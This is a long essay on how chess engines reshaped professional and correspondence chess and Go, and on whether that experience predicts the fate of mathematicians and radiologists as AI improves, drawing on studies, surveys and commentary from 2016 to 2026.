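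Prize money for the world title match has fallen since before Deep Blue. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, which would be more than $7 million in 2024 prices, while Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024. The fall probably has more to do with the sponsors and splits of the 1990s than with computers, as Kasparov had left FIDE to play for a rival title in 1993. Engines did end one source of income, which was playing matches against them. Kramnik received $500,000 for losing to Deep Fritz in 2006 and would have received $1 million for winning, but nobody pays for such matches now because everyone knows the engine would win.

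Haggstrom argues that the survival of chess offers mathematicians little comfort, because society pays for mathematics mainly for its uses. Few chess players have ever lived from prizes, and Haggstrom repeats a common estimate that fewer than a hundred earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees. Several thousand more get by on a mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. Streaming has added a new kind of chess career that depends only partly on playing skill. Levy Rozman, the most popular chess presenter on YouTube, is a strong player but not a grandmaster.

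Elite human tournaments also still draw large fields. The World Cup in November 2025 began with 206 players, and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan became its youngest winner (FIDE, 2025).

### How engines changed the way people play

Professionals now check opening ideas with an engine before a game and memorise the results, often for twenty moves or more. This has made openings more laborious but also richer in some ways, because engines revived moves that people had dismissed. After DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017, grandmasters began to copy the way it pushed the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. Preparation can be decisive, but even a powerful computer doesn't guarantee a win. Veselin Topalov lost his 2010 title match after preparing on one of IBM's supercomputers, according to the company's *Deep Blue*.

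IBM also credits computer training for most of India's rise as a chess power. That is partly right, since a child far from any grandmaster can now get excellent analysis for free, but India also had Viswanathan Anand, who became a grandmaster in 1988 and inspired a generation of players. Gukesh, who became world champion at 18, trained without engines until he was already a strong grandmaster, because his early coach wanted him to get used to calculating for himself.

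Players also make fewer mistakes. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the difference to skill. Engines can't be the whole reason, because Kasparov and Karpov drew 40 of the 48 games in their unfinished match of 1984–85.

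Some chess customs have disappeared. After a tournament game, the two opponents used to work out together where the turning point had been. Haggstrom regrets that many now just check the engine's evaluation. Organisers also used to stop long games overnight and resume them the next day, and players and their helpers would stay up analysing the position. Organisers ended this practice in the 1990s, partly because computers could by then do much of the analysis, and games now finish in one sitting.

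Some players want to make preparation useless by shuffling the pieces on the back row before the game, which gives 960 starting positions. Bobby Fischer proposed this in 1996, before Deep Blue had won a match, mainly because he was tired of memorised openings. Carlsen is now its best-known supporter. Shuffling limits how much engines can help a player beforehand, when no arbiter can stop anyone from using one.

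### What people learn from a chess computer

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) tests whether practising against a machine makes people better at chess. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get one until about 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. The study compares the two groups before, during and after this gap in access, using more than 500,000 tournament games by about 20,000 players.

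Western players gained about 11 points on the Elo scale, on which a novice has about 800 and the world champion close to 2,900. That makes a player about three per cent more likely to beat someone who had been their equal. The gain is small, but Gaessler and Piezunka could tell only whether a player lived where computers were on sale, not whether they owned one, so the effect on those who practised with them was probably larger. The gap opened after 1977 and closed after 1989, as would be expected if computers were the cause.

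Other details support this explanation. Early machines always opened the same way as White, so their owners usually took White themselves, and Western players improved most with White. Only players weaker than the machines of the day got better. Players who lived where there were few tournaments gained more than those who already had plenty of opponents.

Players who had access to chess computers became worse at punishing the blunders that tired human opponents make, because the computers, though weak in some positions, didn't make blunders of that kind. These players also entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they no longer needed them for practice. The study's data end in 2000, so it mostly covers machines that were weaker than Kasparov. Today's learners have more choice, including Maia, a program that researchers released in 2020. It was trained on millions of online games to predict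 the moves of players at a given level, including their mistakes.

### Teams of people and engines

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player had a computer beside the board. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

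People came to call a human player paired with a chess engine a centaur, after the half-human creature of Greek myth. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which engine to trust and at getting it to analyze the right positions more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than the strength of either the player or the machine.

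Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same people's results in ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments (where humans play with the help of engines) and tournaments between engines. They found that ordinary chess skill no longer gave anyone an advantage when engines were available. People still differed in how well they worked with an engine, but that ability was unrelated or even negatively related to their ordinary skill. Adding engines therefore changed who did well at chess, and a grandmaster who moved into centaur events kept little of their earlier advantage.

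Jon Edwards, the correspondence chess champion, gives an example of what a person could still contribute in the 2010s. In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move and send it by post or, now, online. In one position, a respected book recommended castling, and the engines of the time also recommended it because it kept White a pawn ahead. But Black could then block the pawn permanently, making the endgame a certain draw. Edwards saw this and instead played a rook move that led to a won endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

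That gap closed when engines replaced hand-written features like Deep Blue's with their own estimates of a position, learned from millions of games. These networks are much better at the long-term judgement that people had been supplying. Haggstrom dates the end of centaur chess to the late 2010s. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre slowly for small advantages where the pawns are locked together. He tried this in the final that made him world champion, spending 37 moves getting an opponent to advance one pawn. He thought he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw in that case. He chose another plan, and the game was drawn anyway.

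### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players work alone at home, so nobody can see whether they are using an engine. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) therefore allows engines, and since January it has explicitly required every event it rates to allow them (ICCF, 2026). In practice, its world championship is a competition between centaurs, or humans playing with engines.

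Wins have become rare in world championship correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. According to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of that final's 136 games were drawn, and one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games.

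The next final began in 2022 with 17 players. One of them, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died in December 2023 with ten games unfinished, and the ICCF awarded those games to his opponents. The other 126 games were all drawn, so those ten opponents shared the title. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) jokes that so many draws were no wonder with 17 copies of the engine Stockfish playing. Another commenter expected a win only if somebody copied a move wrongly. The ICCF has since changed its rules, and adjudicators now decide most games left unfinished by a player's death.

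In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), his other article about winning his title, Edwards insists that when several moves score almost the same, a player would be foolish to accept the engine's first choice and should study grandmaster games instead. He no doubt did this work well, but such work made no difference to the results of the 2022 final, because the defender's engine was good enough to hold every position. The ICCF's top event no longer identifies the best player, but thousands of people still enjoy correspondence chess, and the ICCF is looking for a tie-break that will encourage more adventurous play.

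Correspondence chess organizations can ban engines, as the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) does. Its *Rules of Play* set out a method for detecting offenders, who may still enter CCLA's separate events for players with engines while they serve a sanction. Lichess also forbids engines in its correspondence games, although a contributor to the forum thread *Use of engines in correspondence games* calls the rule very hard to enforce. These bans largely depend on players' honesty, which may be enough for friendly games but would be a poor basis for deciding a world title.

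### Go after AlphaGo

Computers took almost twenty years longer to beat the best players at the board game Go than at chess. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest players of his era, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean professionals' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. Still, being the best human was clearly no longer enough for him, and participation figures don't measure that kind of loss.

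Other Go professionals kept playing, and their play improved. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a modern Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves professionals had made since 1950. Quality had barely changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to choose moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good.

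Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*, studied 749,190 professional Go moves from around the time players first got their own strong Go program. Moves improved then too, most of all early in the game, and became more like the program's suggestions. Choi and colleagues attribute the improvement in early moves to the great uncertainty of opening positions. But the opening is also the easiest part of a game to memorise, so some of the gain may be recall rather than better judgement. Younger players improved more than older ones, which fits either explanation.

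### The rule that keeps engines out

People who say that chess survived computers usually mean games between people, whether over the board or online. These games ban engines during play. FIDE's laws forbid players to use any outside advice or to carry an unapproved electronic device in the playing area. Chess is therefore a case of exclusion as well as peaceful coexistence, since an enforced rule keeps machines out of its core work, choosing moves.

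Competitive human chess probably depends on the ban on engine help. Haggstrom is right that fans care about what Carlsen is thinking and not about which engine is strongest, but they can only watch him think if he chooses the moves himself. Correspondence chess had the same rules of play and some very devoted players, but without an enforceable ban its top event became a contest between nearly identical programs. The comparison is imperfect because correspondence chess never had many spectators, and slow play leaves more time to avoid mistakes even without a machine. Still, the decline in wins as engines improved suggests that interest in human play would not have been enough without a ban.

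The ban on engines during tournament games does unusually little harm. Outsiders can still run an engine at home, everyone who enters a tournament agrees to the rule, and players themselves use engines before and after their games. The ban lasts only a few hours, and if either player broke it, neither would get the contest between humans that they came for.

Enforcing the ban on engines is expensive and sometimes unpleasant. Arbiters at top events scan players with metal detectors, and organisers often delay the broadcast so that nobody can send help in time. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted cheating after someone photographed him using a phone in a toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE banned him for six years. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St Louis after losing to Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated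 online when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board, and nobody has produced proof that he did. The two sides settled the resulting lawsuit in 2023. Because a brilliant move now invites suspicion, engines can harm even players who never use them.

The ban on engine help works best where games are short and somebody is watching. Chess sites compare players' moves with an engine's choices, and Chess.com was already closing hundreds of accounts a day for cheating in 2020. Players in its prize events have to show their screens and themselves on camera. These checks would be impractical in the International Correspondence Chess Federation's world championship, where players get 50 days for every ten moves and can play from home.

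## Whether the chess result carries over to mathematics and medicine

Chess organisers can ban engines because the people who pay for chess want to watch people play. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician and national chess master, argued in August 2026 that mathematicians have very little support of that kind. His essay is a careful reply to the claim that mathematics will survive because chess did.

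### What people pay for

In the late 1990s a team-mate urged Haggstrom, then just past 30, to work seriously on his chess before it was too late to improve. He declined. He got much the same enjoyment from chess and mathematics, but mathematics also gave him a salary and some respect outside a small circle of enthusiasts.

He thinks society treats the two the same way. Chess exists because some people like playing it and others, mostly players themselves, like watching grandmasters. An amateur who let a machine choose the moves would have no reason to play. Spectators could watch engines instead, but they want to see how Hikaru Nakamura reacts when Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly sacrifices a pawn, and to imagine what he is thinking.

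Governments spend far more on mathematics than on chess, and Haggstrom thinks this is because engineers, scientists and economists use it. Someone driving over a bridge wants it to stay up and doesn't care who did the calculations. If AI produces better mathematics than people do, and more cheaply, society has little reason to pay mathematicians to do it. Haggstrom therefore calls the hope that mathematicians draw from chess very faint. He accepts that AI might stop improving before it reaches that point, but doesn't expect it to.

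This argument is convincing for bridges. But most mathematicians never sell anything to engineers, so it also has to hold for the other work universities and governments pay them to do.

### Teaching, pure research and art

According to Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, mathematics departments at most universities justify their size mainly by teaching undergraduates, such as engineers who need calculus. An AI that proves theorems doesn't threaten the income from that teaching, though an AI that tutors students might. Etingof and Gerovitch expect demand for human teachers to continue, because students have had excellent lectures online for years and still go to university. Haggstrom instead agrees with the blogger Fernando Borretti that AI will probably become better than people at teaching mathematics too.

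Students may work harder for a person than for a machine that teaches better, so Etingof and Gerovitch are probably right for some years. But this would protect teaching jobs rather than research, because a university could keep every calculus class and give the people who teach them no time for research. Many lecturers already have jobs like this.

Haggstrom concedes that governments also fund pure mathematics with no obvious use, but he believes this money would shrink to almost nothing if mathematics as a whole were less useful. Etingof and Gerovitch reply that society has long paid for pure mathematics because knowledge is worth having. They have a point, since the James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion and wasn't built to help engineers. But astronomers are happy to let software find the galaxies. Taxpayers who want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true now have an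 answer from Alpöge and Claude. If they value knowledge for its own sake, they have a reason to pay people who can understand and explain the proof, but little reason to pay anyone to look for one without AI.

Some mathematicians would still have jobs even if governments lost all interest in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch note that donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts specifically for the subject, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else.

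Others defend mathematics as an art, but Haggstrom thinks its audience is too small for that argument to work. Opera lovers already struggle to justify their subsidies to people who prefer pop music, and only specialists in the same subfield can enjoy a beautiful new proof. He also doubts that simple classical ideas will ever attract a mass following. Grant Sanderson's channel 3Blue1Brown, which has millions of subscribers, suggests otherwise. But one presenter can serve all those viewers, as Levy Rozman does in chess, so even a large audience for mathematics would support few mathematicians.

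### Four reasons to keep a person

Haggstrom's explanation of why chess survived is that people value the human performance. Human work can also continue beside a better machine because the buyer needs a person to understand something, because a law or rule requires a person, or because the machine does only some of the tasks. Chess, mathematics and medicine rely on these reasons to very different degrees:

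| Reason | Chess | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People value the human performance | The main reason | Contests and recreation, with little money in them | Comfort and conversation, but rarely diagnosis itself |
| The buyer needs a person to understand | Pupils who pay a coach | Students, and firms that need someone to judge what a theorem covers | Patients who want someone to explain their options and notice errors |
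| A law or rule requires a person | Tournament bans on engines | Nothing comparable | Licensing and payment rules |
| The machine does only some of the tasks | True of teams of people and engines until the late 2010s | Choosing questions, building theories and explaining proofs, for now | Examining, consulting and carrying out procedures |

School competitions are the part of mathematics most like chess. Pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad work without even a calculator, because the contest tests what they can do themselves. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard on the Olympiad's problems, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, but that is no reason for the pupils to stop competing. Hardly any adult earns a living from such competitions, though.

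Few patients care whether a human read their X-ray, as long as it was read correctly, but many care who tells them the result. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas who also carries out procedures, points out that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand.

Some of these reasons will last longer than others. Chess fans kept preferring human games as engines grew stronger, so that preference doesn't depend on machines being weak. A law lasts until legislators change it. The least secure reason is that a machine can do only some of the tasks, because this stops being true as the machine improves. In chess, people could add something useful to an engine's analysis for about twenty years after Kasparov's match with Topalov in León, but they no longer can. Mathematical research has no licensing laws and few spectators, so it relies heavily on machines being unable to do some of its tasks.

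### How automating a task affects jobs

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a standard economic model of automation, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour (the displacement effect). But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and people get more work in the tasks that machines can't do. New tasks may also appear in which people have the advantage. For example, when spreadsheets took over accountants' routine calculations in the 1990s, accountants moved into advising clients.

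Cheaper products and new tasks won't necessarily make up for displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly. They are particularly worried about mediocre machines, which are just cheap enough to replace workers but don't lower prices enough to create much work elsewhere.

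Suppose that radiologists spend 40% of their day reading scans, and that AI cuts reading time by 44%, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial. Time per case then falls by 17.6% (0.44 × 0.40). A hospital that needed ten radiologists for 1,000 cases a week now needs 8.24, and keeping all ten busy would take about 1,214 cases (1,000 ÷ 0.824), a rise of about 21%. If cases rise by less than that, the hospital needs fewer radiologists, and if they rise by more, it needs to hire.

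The answer depends heavily on how much of the day a radiologist spends reading scans. One who works from home and only reads scans would need 79% more cases to stay fully employed. The example also assumes that a radiologist's other work grows in proportion to the number of cases, which is roughly true of phoning other doctors with results but not of teaching trainees.

A 44% saving is also optimistic for most scans. Most of the saving in Sweden came from dropping the second of two readers, and most American scans have only one. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists down because they have to check everything the software flags.

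### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though in the longer quotation in Inside Story (2025) he said it might take ten.

A student who ignored him and started medical school that year would have qualified as a radiologist about when the ten years ran out, and entered a strong job market. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 radiology vacancies, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten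 years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to grow by another 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. In November 2026 Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, still described a shortage. He runs a company that makes imaging AI, so he would benefit if hospitals worried about one.

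Pay is a better guide to demand for radiologists than their number, because hospital training places limit how quickly that number can change. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that average pay had risen 48% since 2015. American prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real increase was closer to a tenth, which is still healthy growth.

Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had only been about analysing images. Even in that narrower sense, he was partly wrong about the timing, because the tools in use are still limited.

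### Why radiologists are still in demand

Radiologists are still in demand partly because AI hasn't yet taken over much of their scan reading. Mousa explains that most products look for one abnormality in one kind of scan, and that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a tool moves to a different hospital. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), compares medical AI with the first self-driving cars, which needed more people to run than an ordinary car does.

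Earlier software of this kind disappointed in medicine. From 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, paid radiologists extra for using it on mammograms, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of them. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from community clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The Swedish trial shows that newer AI can do much better, so this history is more useful for explaining why radiologists have kept their jobs until now than for predicting the next ten years.

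Demand is the other big reason. Around 2000, hospitals began to replace X-ray film with digital images, which made reading faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and nobody was laid off. Doctors elsewhere responded to faster results by ordering more scans. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Radiology caseloads then grew by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population was ageing. If the total number of scans grew by that much, the increase would be slightly more than the 21% needed in the example above.

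Licensing and payment rules stop hospitals from removing radiologists altogether. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final read, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software made alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks they could already replace a great many radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* strongly disagrees, arguing that AI isn't ready. But the licensing and payment rules don't set how long the doctor has to spend on each scan, so they can explain why hospitals still have radiologists but not why hospitals want more of them.

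Economists often give a different explanation, that reading is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Christoph Herpfer of the University of Virginia argues that if AI takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others. In support of this, a study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. But somebody has to want to pay for more of those other tasks. Many radiologists also do little besides reading. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that half of American radiologists did no work related to hands-on procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008. The variety of radiologists' tasks therefore probably explains less than growing demand does.

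Growth in demand may not keep up with better AI. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) gives three views of the job in 2035. Amine Korchi, a radiologist, expects AI to create so much demand for scans that the profession grows. Jan Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with better jobs. Christoph Agten, another radiologist, expects a split between scarce specialists, doctors who do procedures, and a large group who check AI reports at high speed for modest pay. Agten's scenario is a warning to any profession that relies on the law to protect its jobs, because a rule that a doctor must sign can preserve the job while the work and pay get worse.

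Radiology is therefore good evidence that a job does not necessarily disappear as soon as a machine does well on a test of its main skill. It is much less reassuring for a profession without radiologists' legal protection or growing number of customers.

### David Bessis on the theorem economy

Radiologists bring in a fee for each extra scan they read, but a university doesn't earn more when its mathematicians prove an extra theorem. Cheaper theorems therefore won't create jobs for mathematicians the way cheaper scans did for radiologists. David Bessis explains in *The fall of the theorem economy* why theorems have nonetheless been so important to mathematicians' careers.

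Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, thinks his best theorem is one he never wrote up. He announced it in the last line of his slides at a conference in Lausanne, hoping that a younger mathematician would publish a proof. Nobody did, and he now thinks that claiming the result removed the reward for proving it. His most original work was a set of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. Others later used the paper's language in a 700-page book, but he made his name by using one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

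Like Ravi Vakil, Bessis sees solved problems as a proxy for understanding. He adds that mathematicians created value with new concepts but earned their jobs with theorems, which was fine while the same people supplied both. AI can supply a theorem without a concept that people can use, so mathematicians lose the reward for theorems and their work on concepts goes unpaid.

He gives an example from early 2026. Volunteers were several years into writing Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs in Lean, in a form that other mathematicians could build on. The company Math Inc drew on their work and announced a finished version of its own, which was 200,000 lines long and very hard to reuse. Turning it into something useful would be more valuable than the announcement, but whoever did it would get little credit.

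Bessis also imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year, in two million lines of Lean that nobody could understand. He didn't expect exactly this to happen. The proof that Alpöge released in November had about 17 million lines.

His forecast for the profession was bleak: "Students will desert. Money will dry up." He still expects human mathematics to survive in a changed form, and he rejects the idea that it will become a hobby like chess. He argues that learning mathematics changes how people see the world, and that they will want this even when machines can answer every question. He compares it with going to the gym, which people still do although industrial robots are much stronger.

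The comparison with the gym is good, but it supports less than Bessis wants. People pay to use a gym, and some pay a trainer, but nobody pays them a salary to lift weights. If mathematics is exercise for the mind, the public has a good reason to employ teachers and a weaker one to employ researchers. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay doubted that the public had ever been paying for theorems. The professor wrote that most people have no idea what mathematicians do and probably assume, correctly, that they get paid to teach.

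### Mathematicians' jobs and funding in 2026

The best evidence about jobs is a survey that MIT researchers published on 29 October. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that 268 early-career mathematicians from nearly 60 institutions took part, most of them graduate students. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9% said they had become more likely to stay. Most (76%) expected AI to make it harder to find a permanent job, and 7% expected AI to make it easier. More than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research.

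These answers are about expectations, and people who feel strongly may have been more likely to respond. Even before AI could prove theorems, most people who started an academic career in mathematics left it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) puts the share of PhDs who get a permanent academic post at about 30%. But the survey asked how people's plans had changed since July, and such a large change in a few months is hard to attribute to the usual pessimism about jobs.

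It is too early to say whether students are staying away from mathematics, because many American departments were still accepting applications in early December for doctoral places that start in 2027. The number of doctorates is small, and so easy to disrupt. American universities award about 2,000 a year in mathematics and statistics (Saunders, 2026, *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*). More than three times that many radiology jobs were vacant in May 2026.

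Funding cuts at the US National Science Foundation, which AI did not cause, have also affected mathematics. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* reports that the agency cancelled or cut support for conferences, institutes and young researchers. It withdrew funding from one meeting of the Association for Women in Mathematics four business days before the meeting began. If mathematicians lose jobs over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how many of those losses AI caused.

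A government that wants to save money could also use AI as an excuse for further cuts if voters believe AI has replaced mathematicians, even if it hasn't. Two of the mathematicians and scholars Understanding AI interviewed at the July congress pointed to a White House report that used AI in mathematics as a case study to argue for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions.

### Those who expect little loss soon

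Not everyone expects the profession to shrink soon. In February 2026 Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, agreed with him about the state of the art but warned that it could change quickly. It also suggested treating the future of mathematics and the future of mathematicians as separate questions. Correspondence chess supports this distinction, because people still play it even though there is no longer any real contest between its best players.

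Many of the 20 or so mathematicians interviewed in July also expected AI to help them rather than replace them. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they contained anything he needed. He now uses AI to go directly to the relevant results, and feels more motivated to read them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said people found AI less threatening as a search engine than when it proves theorems, and that early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious.

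In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) gave the clearest reason for short-term optimism. AI had succeeded by finding counterexamples or applying known techniques where experts hadn't thought to use them, but it had not yet built a substantial new theory. The essay expected AI to do that, probably sooner rather than later. Within about three months, AI had resolved Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, so the case for optimism now depends on fewer tasks.

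New tasks may also appear, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows. OpenAI's ten results in August included an infinite structure called a non-sofic group, which no finite structure can approximate. It filled a gap between two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof. Bessis thinks the profession has never properly rewarded this kind of work. Thom is already a professor, but a student who wrote such a paper in 2027 would need a hiring committee to give them credit for it.
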